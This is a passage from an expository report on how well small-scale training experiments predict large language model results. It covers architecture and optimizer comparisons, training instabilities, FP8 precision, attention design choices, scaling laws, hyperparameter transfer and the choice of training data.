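One result from Tay and colleagues shows how a large test can mislead. Their mixture-of-experts model, the Switch Transformer, beat the standard design at the four smaller sizes but lost at the largest, 30 billion parameters, where its loss was 1.62 against the standard design's 1.49. This apparent reversal conflicts with the later studies in the previous section, which found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. Tay and colleagues themselves warn that they had scaled up the largest Switch model poorly. A developer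 who trusted that run over the smaller ones would have dropped one of the most useful ideas in the field.

The gated function's lead in the table disappears at 3 billion parameters, but that result may also be misleading. Developers went on to adopt SwiGLU almost everywhere. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, a faster alternative, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage in training loss grew with model size and reached 1%, although it ran up to 5% slower. The models were nGPTs, a Transformer variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length.

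In Zhao and colleagues' tests, squared ReLU beat SwiGLU on benchmarks by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.9 points at 3 billion. In a separate study of nGPT models with 30 billion parameters, SwiGLU had the lower training loss. The ranking may therefore reverse with scale, in which case a researcher relying on the smaller tests could have chosen the worse option for 30 billion. The reversal is uncertain because the two studies used different architectures, and one measured benchmark scores while the other measured loss. The nGPT models were also trained on most of their text at least twice, so part of SwiGLU's advantage could come from better memorization.

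Small tests are better at sorting good ideas from bad ones than at ranking the good ones. Zhao and colleagues retrained some of their variants with 3 billion parameters. All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, and the two clear failures still lost to it. But the order of the seven changed completely. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination that had shown no significant gain at the smaller size came first.

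Much of this reshuffling is unsurprising given the noise, because the seven changes had similar gains to begin with. The agreement on which changes help is also weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once. If that run happened to go badly, all seven changes would have looked better than they are.

When a gain falls steadily as models grow, tests at several sizes can reveal the trend while the models are still cheap to train. In the optimizer study, the drop was only faintly visible below a billion parameters and became clear at 1.2 billion, which is still tiny by current standards. But the same runs can't show whether the gain settles at 1.05×, disappears or turns into a loss at frontier scale.

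### Instability in deeper networks

Hyper-connections are a change to the residual connection, the part of a Transformer that carries information from layer to layer. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running signal:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

Repeating this over many layers gives the original signal plus the sum of the layer outputs. An unchanged copy of the early signal therefore reaches the end of the network, and training corrections can flow back along the same path, which keeps deep networks trainable.

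Hyper-connections replace the single signal with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them, and a small matrix H of learned numbers mixes the streams between layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a preliminary test in which the whole method lowered the loss by 0.027, with the mixing matrix alone accounting for 0.022.

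The mixing matrix is also the source of the trouble. An early signal now passes through a product of matrices on its way to the last layer:

H_(L−1) · H_(L−2) · … · H_l · x_l

The original method doesn't limit the size of this product. If each matrix amplifies the signal by 14%, the signal grows about 50-fold after 30 matrices and more than 2,500-fold after 60. The same multiplication affects the corrections flowing backward. A shallow model can therefore tolerate matrices that would destabilize a deep one, and training can push the matrices further from harmless values as it goes on.

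Xie and colleagues observed this in a 27-billion-parameter model. The largest amplification reached about 3,000, and the loss jumped unexpectedly around step 12,000.

Their repair, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires all entries of the mixing matrices to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the average over the streams unchanged. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the constraints also hold for the product across any number of layers. The method makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting matrices meet the constraints only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6.

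Hyper-connections also add training time that FLOP counts don't measure. With four streams, the chip moves about eleven times as much data for each residual step. Xie and colleagues reduced the extra training time to 6.7% by rewriting the low-level code.

The repaired version's final loss was 0.021 lower than the standard model's, and this advantage shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek later used this version in its V4 models. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the restriction limits what the mixing can express and proposes a different constraint.

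Despite the jump in loss, the 27-billion-parameter model using the original method beat the standard one on all eight benchmarks Xie and colleagues report, for instance by 63.0 to 59.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The jump was still a warning about larger runs, where a worse one could do far more harm.

Zhao and colleagues' version of hyper-connections trained stably in a model with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, but broke down about 40% of the way through training in one with 28 layers and 3 billion parameters. They had implemented only part of the method, and it scored two points below the baseline even in the smaller model, so its failure is weak evidence about the full method.

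HybridNorm is the more worrying case, because it was one of the two changes that had passed Zhao and colleagues' test at the smaller size. At 3 billion parameters, it broke down with all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000. The size of the corrections, a common warning sign, looked normal just before each breakdown. Zhao and colleagues attribute the breakdowns to the normalization HybridNorm uses, which is known to let the variation in a network's values grow with depth. They used the same learning rate at both sizes, so a lower one might have prevented the breakdowns.

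Comparing the final losses of shallow models would not have predicted these failures. For hyper-connections, it seems feasible to run a better small test by training a narrow model with as many layers as the large one and measuring the product of its mixing matrices. A researcher could have seen from the formula alone that this test was needed. There was no such warning sign for HybridNorm, but a trial run at the larger size would have revealed its failure in less than a tenth of the planned steps.

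### Low-precision training that fails late

Most developers train in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses only 8, which makes arithmetic faster but can represent far fewer values. The software therefore rescales each block of numbers so that the largest fits. If one number is much larger than the rest, rescaling makes the others so small that they are rounded crudely or to zero.

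In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained with FP8 on up to 2 trillion tokens, 20 times more than anyone had before, and ran into instabilities that shorter runs had not revealed. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) reports that Fishman and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model began to diverge after 200 billion tokens. The 20-fold increase implies that earlier tests had stopped at around 100 billion tokens, half the number at which this model began to diverge.

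The cause was SwiGLU. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a smooth gate and multiplies the results. Early in training the two sets of weights are unrelated, and the two sums are rarely both very large. Fishman and colleagues found that the weights gradually align over prolonged training. Once they are nearly equal, the output for a large input is roughly the square of the weighted sum, so a sum of 100 gives an output of about 10,000. BF16 has enough range to represent such outliers, but in FP8 they swamp the other values.

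Fishman and colleagues' fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, adds scaling factors that limit the outliers. With this and other changes, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in FP8 that matched the BF16 version, with about 34% more throughput.

Later reports describe similar problems. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes switching an 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 late in training, after about 8 trillion tokens. The switch made training 26% faster and raised the loss by only about 0.01. The loss then stayed stable for 300 billion tokens before rising substantially, and the developers went back to their earlier format. They later got more stable FP8 training from a design that changes the order of the normalization steps and produces far fewer outliers. *PowLU* (2026) also reports severe outliers with SwiGLU, in a 7.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model after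 400 billion tokens, and proposes a replacement function.

A conventional small test, with fewer parameters and fewer tokens, would have missed the problem because the weights needed time to align. A brief FP8 trial on a model that has already trained for a long time is not enough either. The Apertus developers in effect ran such a trial, and their model ran without trouble for longer than many complete experiments.

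Training a small model for a very long time might have revealed the problem. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 100-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.8×10^20 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what Fishman and colleagues had used when their run began to diverge. But it is uncertain whether the weights in such a small model would align at a similar point. Tracking the largest values in each layer during an ordinary BF16 run looks safer, since the outliers grow before they do any damage.

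### MiniMax, Moonshot and the cost of attention

Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Developers have long looked for alternatives that need less. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, somewhat like an LSTM. Sliding-window attention compares each token with only the most recent ones, perhaps a few thousand. Hybrid models use one of these methods in most layers and full attention in the rest.

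The Chinese company MiniMax found that efficient attention designs matched full attention in smaller tests, but it returned to full attention in every layer of its M2 model. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. jianyuh (2026) notes in *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* that the developers had first experimented heavily with sliding-window hybrids. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that they chose full attention because efficient attention could not yet reliably beat it in a production system.

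VentureBeat reports that in MiniMax's tests, the more efficient attention methods damaged multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect several clues scattered through a long document. This weakness is plausible because a fixed-size memory has to discard details before it is clear which ones will matter, and a sliding window loses direct access to anything outside it. Full attention keeps direct access to all the earlier text.

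Loss is a poor guide to this kind of damage, because most tokens are easy to predict without combining information from distant parts of the text. Zhao and colleagues measured a similar mismatch between loss and benchmark scores at 1.2 billion parameters. Compared with the baseline, a variant called sigmoid attention raised loss by only 2.4% but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks, while a second variant raised loss by 3% and scored 6 points lower.

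A small test could therefore have caught part of MiniMax's problem if it had used tasks that require finding and combining information from distant parts of the text. But the test model has to be good enough at those tasks for a loss of ability to be visible, which may rule out the smallest experiments. A model that can't solve multi-hop problems with full attention will do no worse with a version that uses less compute.

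Moonshot published the opposite result in October 2025, the same week that MiniMax's explanation was circulating. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented a hybrid that combines a new form of linear attention with some layers of full attention. Moonshot reports that the hybrid beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. The model has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It cut the memory needed to store information about earlier tokens by up to 75%, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

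The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Moonshot tested a new method with better control over what the memory keeps, so MiniMax's experience with other designs doesn't refute Moonshot's results. The companies also applied different standards. Moonshot's researchers compared models they had trained themselves, whereas MiniMax needed something dependable enough for its main product. On the day MiniMax's statement appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tscholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to readers who took it to mean that efficient attention was dead.

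But Moonshot's model has less than a third of M2's active parameters. MiniMax had already seen good small-scale results fail to carry over to larger models, so *Kimi Linear* doesn't establish what would happen in a model of M2's size. M2 is itself far from the frontier. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, several hundred times less than Parekh's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Recent frontier models that use linear attention combine it with either a few layers of full attention or sliding windows, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). MiniMax is changing its approach again, and VentureBeat reports that the company's upcoming M3 will use sparse attention, which processes only selected parts of the earlier text.

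## How large runs are predicted from small ones, and where the prediction errs

MiniMax found that good results in small models did not carry over to larger ones. Developers try to catch such failures by testing an idea at several sizes and projecting the trend upward. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But an earlier projection from small runs was badly wrong and led developers to build models much too large for the amount of text they trained on.

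### From a small test to a decision

The researcher tunes the old and new methods on a small model, runs both through a scaling ladder, and fits a scaling law to each method's losses. If the projected gain at the target size is big enough, the laboratory tries the idea in a larger test and eventually in a near-frontier experiment. Otherwise, it drops the idea.

Researchers at Meta have turned the final decision into a statistical rule for recommendation systems, which suggest films or posts to users. In one example from Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, telling a model the genre of each film made its recommendations worse with little training data and better with the full amount. A single small test would have led them to reject a useful change. Simply moving the test to a larger size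 would not have been safe either, because different kinds of changes gave different signals at the small sizes. Instead they fit the formula

log L = a + b·log N + c·log D

to several small runs, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. From the fit they calculate the probability that the changed model will beat the known loss of the full-size baseline. A company might require a 90% probability of at least a 1% improvement, since a marginal gain may not justify the added complexity.

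Five training runs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of full size, with the data reduced in proportion, together use 55% as much compute as one full run. A frontier developer can't use that much compute to test every idea, so it has to stop at much smaller sizes and extrapolate much further.

Five runs also give a rather uncertain answer. With three fitted constants, the projected loss must be about 1.9 standard errors below the baseline's to reach 90% confidence, whereas 1.3 would be enough with many runs. The calculation also assumes that the formula holds up to full size.

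A newer learning-rate schedule has reduced the compute that ladders need. Many schedules lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so each length of training needs its own run. The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Researchers can save copies of the model along the way and finish each with a short decay, so one main run gives results for many amounts of text. Hu and colleagues introduced the schedule in 2024 with MiniCPM, a family of small language models whose settings they had chosen by testing even smaller models.

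### Carrying hyperparameters up

Extensive tuning of a model like GPT-4 isn't feasible, so developers have to choose settings for the largest run that nobody has tried at that size. They either design the network so that the best settings stay the same as it grows, or measure how the best settings shift with model size and extrapolate.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the best settings the same. The problem it solves comes from the width of the network. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from n units in the layer below. AdamW moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however many weights there are, and these small changes tend to push the unit's output in the same direction. The output therefore shifts by an amount proportional to n. A learning rate that works at width 256 has 16 times the effect at width 4,096,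 which may be enough to ruin the run. μP divides the learning rate of the inner weight matrices by the width:

η(n) = η_small · n_small / n

It also rescales the initial weights and the final layer to match. One training step then changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so researchers can reuse the base learning rate they found on a narrow model. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run.

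This argument covers only width, but later work, including a 2026 paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, extends the method to depth, batch size and training length. A new architecture with unfamiliar layer types may still need its own derivation. μP therefore offers the least assurance for such architectures, which are also the ideas that most need testing.

Alternatively, researchers can find the best training settings on several small models and fit a trend. Gundlach and colleagues set their learning rates this way, taking the lowest point of a parabola fitted to the losses at each model size. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) fitted trends for learning rate and batch size on models with 5 to 108 million parameters and checked them at 220 million. The trends became clear only after they also tuned β2, an AdamW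 setting that controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates. Their initial value of 0.95 was too low for small batches. A trend fitted for two settings can therefore fail because the researcher did not tune a third. The search for good settings took about as much compute as the training runs for a scaling law.

Precise laws for how the best hyperparameters change with model size may not be necessary if large models tolerate a wide range of hyperparameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried several formulas for this change on models from 4 million to 268 million parameters. None worked consistently, and a formula that ignored model size did surprisingly well. They suggest that larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameters, so values tuned on a small model need only slight adjustment. But production models can be a thousand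 times larger than the largest one they tested, and a shift too small to matter in their experiments could matter at that scale.

### Successful predictions of loss

OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = a·C^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to smaller models trained with the same methodology as GPT-4. It used the fit to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

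At the same ratio, the largest test for a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP would use 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100 chips at full speed would finish that in little more than a day, but it is thousands of times the compute of the largest runs by Porian and colleagues or Lourie and colleagues. A "small" experiment at a frontier laboratory can therefore be too large for most outside researchers to run.

The GPT-4 result shows that loss can be predictable over a factor of 10,000 in compute, but only for one recipe. To choose between two recipes, a developer has to predict the difference between their losses, which may be smaller than the error in either prediction. OpenAI had also built its infrastructure and optimization methods specifically to behave predictably at different sizes, and nobody knows whether an untested idea will do the same.

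Predictions from open ladders have since held over smaller extrapolations, about 17-fold in compute for Tian and colleagues in 2025 and tenfold for Wang and colleagues in 2026. Other groups have used ladders to predict task scores, which change less regularly with scale than loss does.

Long projections depend heavily on the irreducible loss, the term c in OpenAI's formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and reports that nearly all studies that omit this term find an exponent of about 0.05. In the best-known law that includes it, by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.154.

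Both kinds of formula can fit the same losses over a short range. Hoffmann and colleagues' law gives a loss of 1.69 + (5.4×10^19/C)^0.154 when the developer splits compute optimally, which is 3.54 at 10^18 FLOP and 2.60 at 10^20. A power law without an irreducible term, drawn through these two points, stays within 2% of that law between them. But at 10^24 FLOP the power law predicts a loss of 1.41, while the original law predicts 1.91 and never falls below 1.69 at any amount of compute.

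### The Kaplan rule and its cost

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as a developer's compute C grows, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

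Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and training tokens should both grow at about the same rate, as the square root of compute, or 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 67 billion parameters that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. They used 5.88×10^23 FLOP to train it on about 1.5 trillion tokens. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the same compute would have been used to train a model with about 810 billion parameters on only 120 billion tokens.

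Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error by taking Hoffmann and colleagues' law as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For each compute budget, they put the model size and amount of text from Kaplan and colleagues' rule into their formulas, then calculated how much less compute would reach the same loss with the best split between the two. The table gives values from these formulas.

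| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the Kaplan rule | Gain from switching to the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 193 | 1.5× |
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0× |
| 10^21 | 2.8 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 1.0 | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 0.3 | 7.3× |

The rule was almost exactly right near 10^19 FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but following it became less efficient as compute increased beyond that. The 3.7× gain in Gundlach and colleagues' historical reconstruction is for their 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP. This figure assumes that developers followed the rule before switching, which Gundlach and colleagues concede is unclear for many models.

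To find out why the original exponent was so wrong, Porian and colleagues reproduced the experiment and corrected it one step at a time. They analyzed over 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two web text datasets. The table shows their results on one dataset. Each row keeps the earlier corrections except where noted.

| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
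|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The right comparison for the reproduction is the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues first measured, before they adjusted for their large batches and got 0.73.

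Kaplan and colleagues did not count the computation in a language model's last layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Their compute figures were therefore about 10% too low for the larger models and 90% too low for the smallest.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, and many of the small models reached their compute limit before it ended. These models needed extra text to get past the warmup. This affected larger models less, so the amount of text a model needs seemed to grow very slowly with compute. The fixed batch size of half a million tokens was also far too large for small models, which got only a few hundred training steps.

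Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues got a different exponent because they had not matched the learning rate's decline to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this had little effect on the exponent, and their final setup matched Hoffmann and colleagues' result without lowering the learning rate during training.

Lowering the learning rate reduced the loss substantially, including in larger models. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer reduced it a lot in small models but only marginally in larger ones, which is why these two corrections changed the exponent so much more. Comparisons between sizes remain valid when a flaw harms models of every size about equally, because the whole curve shifts. If the flaw mainly harms small models, it tilts the curve, and the resulting error grows with the length of the extrapolation.

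The quality of the fit did not reveal this problem. A straight line on logarithmic axes explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model sizes in the flawed reproduction, and 99.7% after all the corrections. More small runs with the same recipe would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, got close to the wrong exponent without any badly trained models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' law as the truth and used it to simulate 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters. But they left out the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens themselves, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. If N is the number of other parameters, the total is about

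N + ω·N^(1/3)

where ω is a constant. The second term dominates in tiny models and becomes negligible in large ones, so leaving it out distorts the small end of the scale. The exponent fitted to the simulated models was close to 0.73.

The two explanations overlap but give different weight to poor tuning. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88, so they had more error to attribute to tuning. Both trace the error to choices that distort results most for the smallest models.

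### Scaling laws from tiny models

Kaplan and colleagues' error was an early example of the problems with scaling laws based on small models. A 2025 survey by Li and colleagues found that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that those models were poorly tuned and that good scaling laws exist for models as small as 4 million parameters.

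Their main experiment had about 3,800 runs at seven model sizes, from 4 to 268 million parameters. Each model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, with seven hyperparameters drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They fitted a law to the best results from the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and tested it on larger models.

With 4 random configurations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. A law clearly emerged with 64, but it extrapolated poorly. Only 256 configurations gave an accurate law. Other improvements to the method made the law more precise but were not needed to find it. The most valuable of these was lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which cut the squared prediction error by 98%.

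Small models require many attempts because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. Four random attempts therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one good configuration in the smaller model and a 73% chance in the larger. If every size gets the same small search, the small models end up further from their best loss, which tilts the curve.

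Lourie and colleagues also estimate an "effective number" of hyperparameters, γ, which is roughly the number of independent ways changing the settings affects the loss. They find that γ falls toward 1 as models grow. If random variation between runs is ignored, the expected gap between the best of M attempts and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). An expected gap that takes 100 attempts to reach when γ is 2 takes 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3.

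Small models take so little compute to train that a thorough search is practical. If the amount of training text shrinks in proportion to the model, compute falls with the square of the number of parameters. One run with a billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. At this rate, training 256 configurations at each of the four fitted sizes takes a third as much compute as a single billion-parameter run.

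The study also found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, which seems to conflict with Pearce and Song. But Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and loss changes slowly around the best split of compute between model size and training text. At 10^20 FLOP, a model that follows Kaplan and colleagues' rule gets only 8 tokens per parameter but still wastes less than a fifth of its compute. A law can therefore predict loss well and still lead to a poor split of a much larger compute budget. Lourie and colleagues' models were also never as small as the smallest simulated ones.

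### How errors grow with distance

Even a well-tuned ladder magnifies small errors. If the irreducible loss is known, fitting a scaling law amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithm of the reducible loss. Lourie and colleagues use the standard result that a projection from such a line is a weighted sum of the measurements. For K runs at positions u_1 to u_K on the logarithmic compute axis, the weight of run j in a projection to u* is

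h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average position and S the sum of the squared distances from it.

When runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP are used to predict loss at 10^27 FLOP, their weights in the prediction are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's reducible loss 1% too high, the projected reducible loss at the target is 2% too low. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, this is equivalent to about 24% more compute. A method that is hard to tune in small models can therefore show a false gain at frontier scale.

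These weights and the compute needed for tuning determine the best way to divide a fixed compute budget. In a worked example, Lourie and colleagues put the most runs at the smallest size but most of the compute into a few runs at the largest. A size near the middle of the ladder barely affects the projection and needs very little tuning. The researchers have not yet tried this plan in practice.

In practice the irreducible loss is unknown, and small models give a poor estimate of it because their losses are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues repeatedly sampled 128 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely, and those estimates determined the projections far enough beyond the data. The laws predicted losses well for models about eight times as large as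 the largest fitted one, which use about 64 times the compute. The researchers warn against choosing a method only because it has the lowest projected loss at scales far beyond that.

Estimates of the irreducible loss based on larger models also disagree. Gundlach and colleagues note that Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.8 from the same data. That difference is about as large as the entire reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, which is about 0.11.

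An error in the irreducible loss matters much less if two methods share the same value, because it shifts both projections in the same direction. When Gundlach and colleagues refitted their curves with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2, their estimate of total progress changed much less than when they varied the gap between the exponents. But the result of a comparison can change if each method has its own irreducible loss.

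### A test with a known answer

Transformers rescale the signal at every layer to keep training stable. The original design did this after adding the layer's output to the running signal (post-norm). Current designs usually do it before the signal enters the layer (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. A 2019 study still favored post-norm for translation with plentiful data, and Xiong and colleagues gave the theoretical case for pre-norm in 2020.

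Lourie and colleagues tried to recover this answer from small models by fitting laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checking them at 134 million. They tried 128 configurations per size for pre-norm. For post-norm, which is harder to tune, they tried 511 and 512 at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The 1,535 runs used about as much compute as four or five runs with a billion parameters.

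Pre-norm scaled better over the tested range. If both designs are assumed to have the same irreducible loss, the fit projects that pre-norm's lead will grow with compute, but if each has its own, it projects that post-norm will overtake pre-norm at a size beyond those tested. The check at 134 million parameters could not show which projection was right, because both versions of the fit predicted the losses there about equally well.

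Sharing one value for the irreducible loss is reasonable, since it is supposed to measure how unpredictable the text is, and both designs trained on the same text. But a fitted value can also include a limit of the architecture itself, and assuming that neither design has such a limit rules out one way their ranking could change. Post-norm's projected comeback may also result from poor tuning. If its smallest models were further from their best settings than its larger ones, its curve would look too steep.

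Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was ahead where they had data and easier to tune at every stage. Those reasons are sensible, but they already knew the answer. A team in 2018 with the same two projections would not have known it, and could have defended either design or asked for a larger test. The case was also fairly easy, since a single small test could have shown which design was better. Gundlach and colleagues had found a 1.87× gain from the same change in a model with 3.6 million parameters.

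Trusting scaling laws most near the data they were fitted to works well when the better method is already ahead in small models, but badly when a method starts behind and wins only at scale, because almost all the evidence for that method comes from extrapolation.

The experiments support the claim that well-tuned small models follow scaling laws, and that poor tuning can hide those laws. But the largest model in the study, with 268 million parameters, used only about 1.4×10^19 FLOP, roughly 70 million times less than a 10^27 FLOP run. A harder test would be to take two designs whose ranking at scale nobody knows, publish the projected ranking, and then train both at a much larger size.

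## What small runs say about data, task skills and reinforcement learning

The predictions in the previous section were about loss. Loss works well for choosing between two architectures or optimizers, because both models can train on the same text, but it is much less useful for choosing the training text. Developers care about loss mainly because models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, and that relationship also depends on the training data.

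### Why loss stops being a fair yardstick

Loss depends on both the text and the model. A collection full of repeated advertisements is easy to predict, so a model trained and tested on it could reach a low loss while learning almost nothing. Researchers who compare datasets therefore test every model on the same text, but this favors training data that resembles the test text.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained models with about 420 million parameters on several collections of web text, including C4, a lightly filtered sample of the web, and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. They used a Llama-style Transformer and Mamba, a design that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Of the Mamba models trained on these two collections, each had the lower loss on its own kind of text. On educational pages, the FineWeb-Edu model had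 a loss of 2.90 and the C4 model had 3.31. On C4, their losses were 3.66 and 3.17, respectively.

Results from the same experiments show that averaging over several test texts doesn't solve the problem. The task rows give the loss on the correct answer to a question. The HellaSwag task is to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Measure | Llama, FineWeb-Edu | Llama, C4 | Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, C4 |
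|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on five text collections | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Loss on MMLU answers | 2.24 | 5.33 | 2.14 | 5.04 |
| Loss on HellaSwag answers | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.01 | 2.94 |
| Average loss on five tasks | 4.04 | 4.78 | 3.88 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on text, but the one trained on educational pages scores much higher on general knowledge and slightly lower on everyday scenes. Judged only by the first row, the datasets would look equally good.

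The choice of text on which loss is measured can reverse a comparison between training datasets. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, against loss for models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. The models trained on RedPajama scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 scored higher at a given loss on program code.

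For this reason, researchers who choose data usually score models on tasks, either by counting correct answers or by measuring the probability the models give those answers. Both approaches have problems in small models.

### Equal loss, similar skills

If the training data stays the same, loss is a much better guide to skills. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. For each setup they plotted the loss on a task against the loss on ordinary text, and fitted the curve

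L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that training on that data can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. They then changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

Changing the model size, the length of text it could process at once or the optimizer settings had almost no effect. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba and most changes of tokenizer had little effect, but changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The table shows the same pattern. The two C4 models differ by only 0.03 in average task loss despite their different architectures, while the two Llama models differ by 0.74.

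This result is useful for testing architectures. If two designs trained on the same data have the same skills at the same loss, a researcher only has to find out which one reaches a given loss with less compute. The researcher can make this comparison with small models, even if they can't solve hard problems.

The match is only approximate, though. On FineWeb-Edu, the Mamba model's loss on text was slightly higher than the Llama model's, but its loss on tasks was 0.16 lower. Some existing models that shared parameters between their first and last layers also didn't fit the curve. Zhao and colleagues' sigmoid-attention variant, described earlier, is a clearer exception, because its benchmark scores fell far more than expected from its slightly higher loss.

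The models in *LLMs on the Line* also processed at most about 3,000 tokens at once, so the experiments could not have detected the trouble with long documents that MiniMax reported. Equal loss therefore doesn't prove equal skill when a model uses a new kind of attention, which is one of the cases where developers would most like to rely on loss.

### Why many task scores are still hard to predict

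Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at a different question: whether scores on a task follow a trend regular enough to extrapolate. They went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of several sizes in 2024. In the good cases, a simple formula links the score y to the loss x:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Scores improved smoothly in this way on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly improving.

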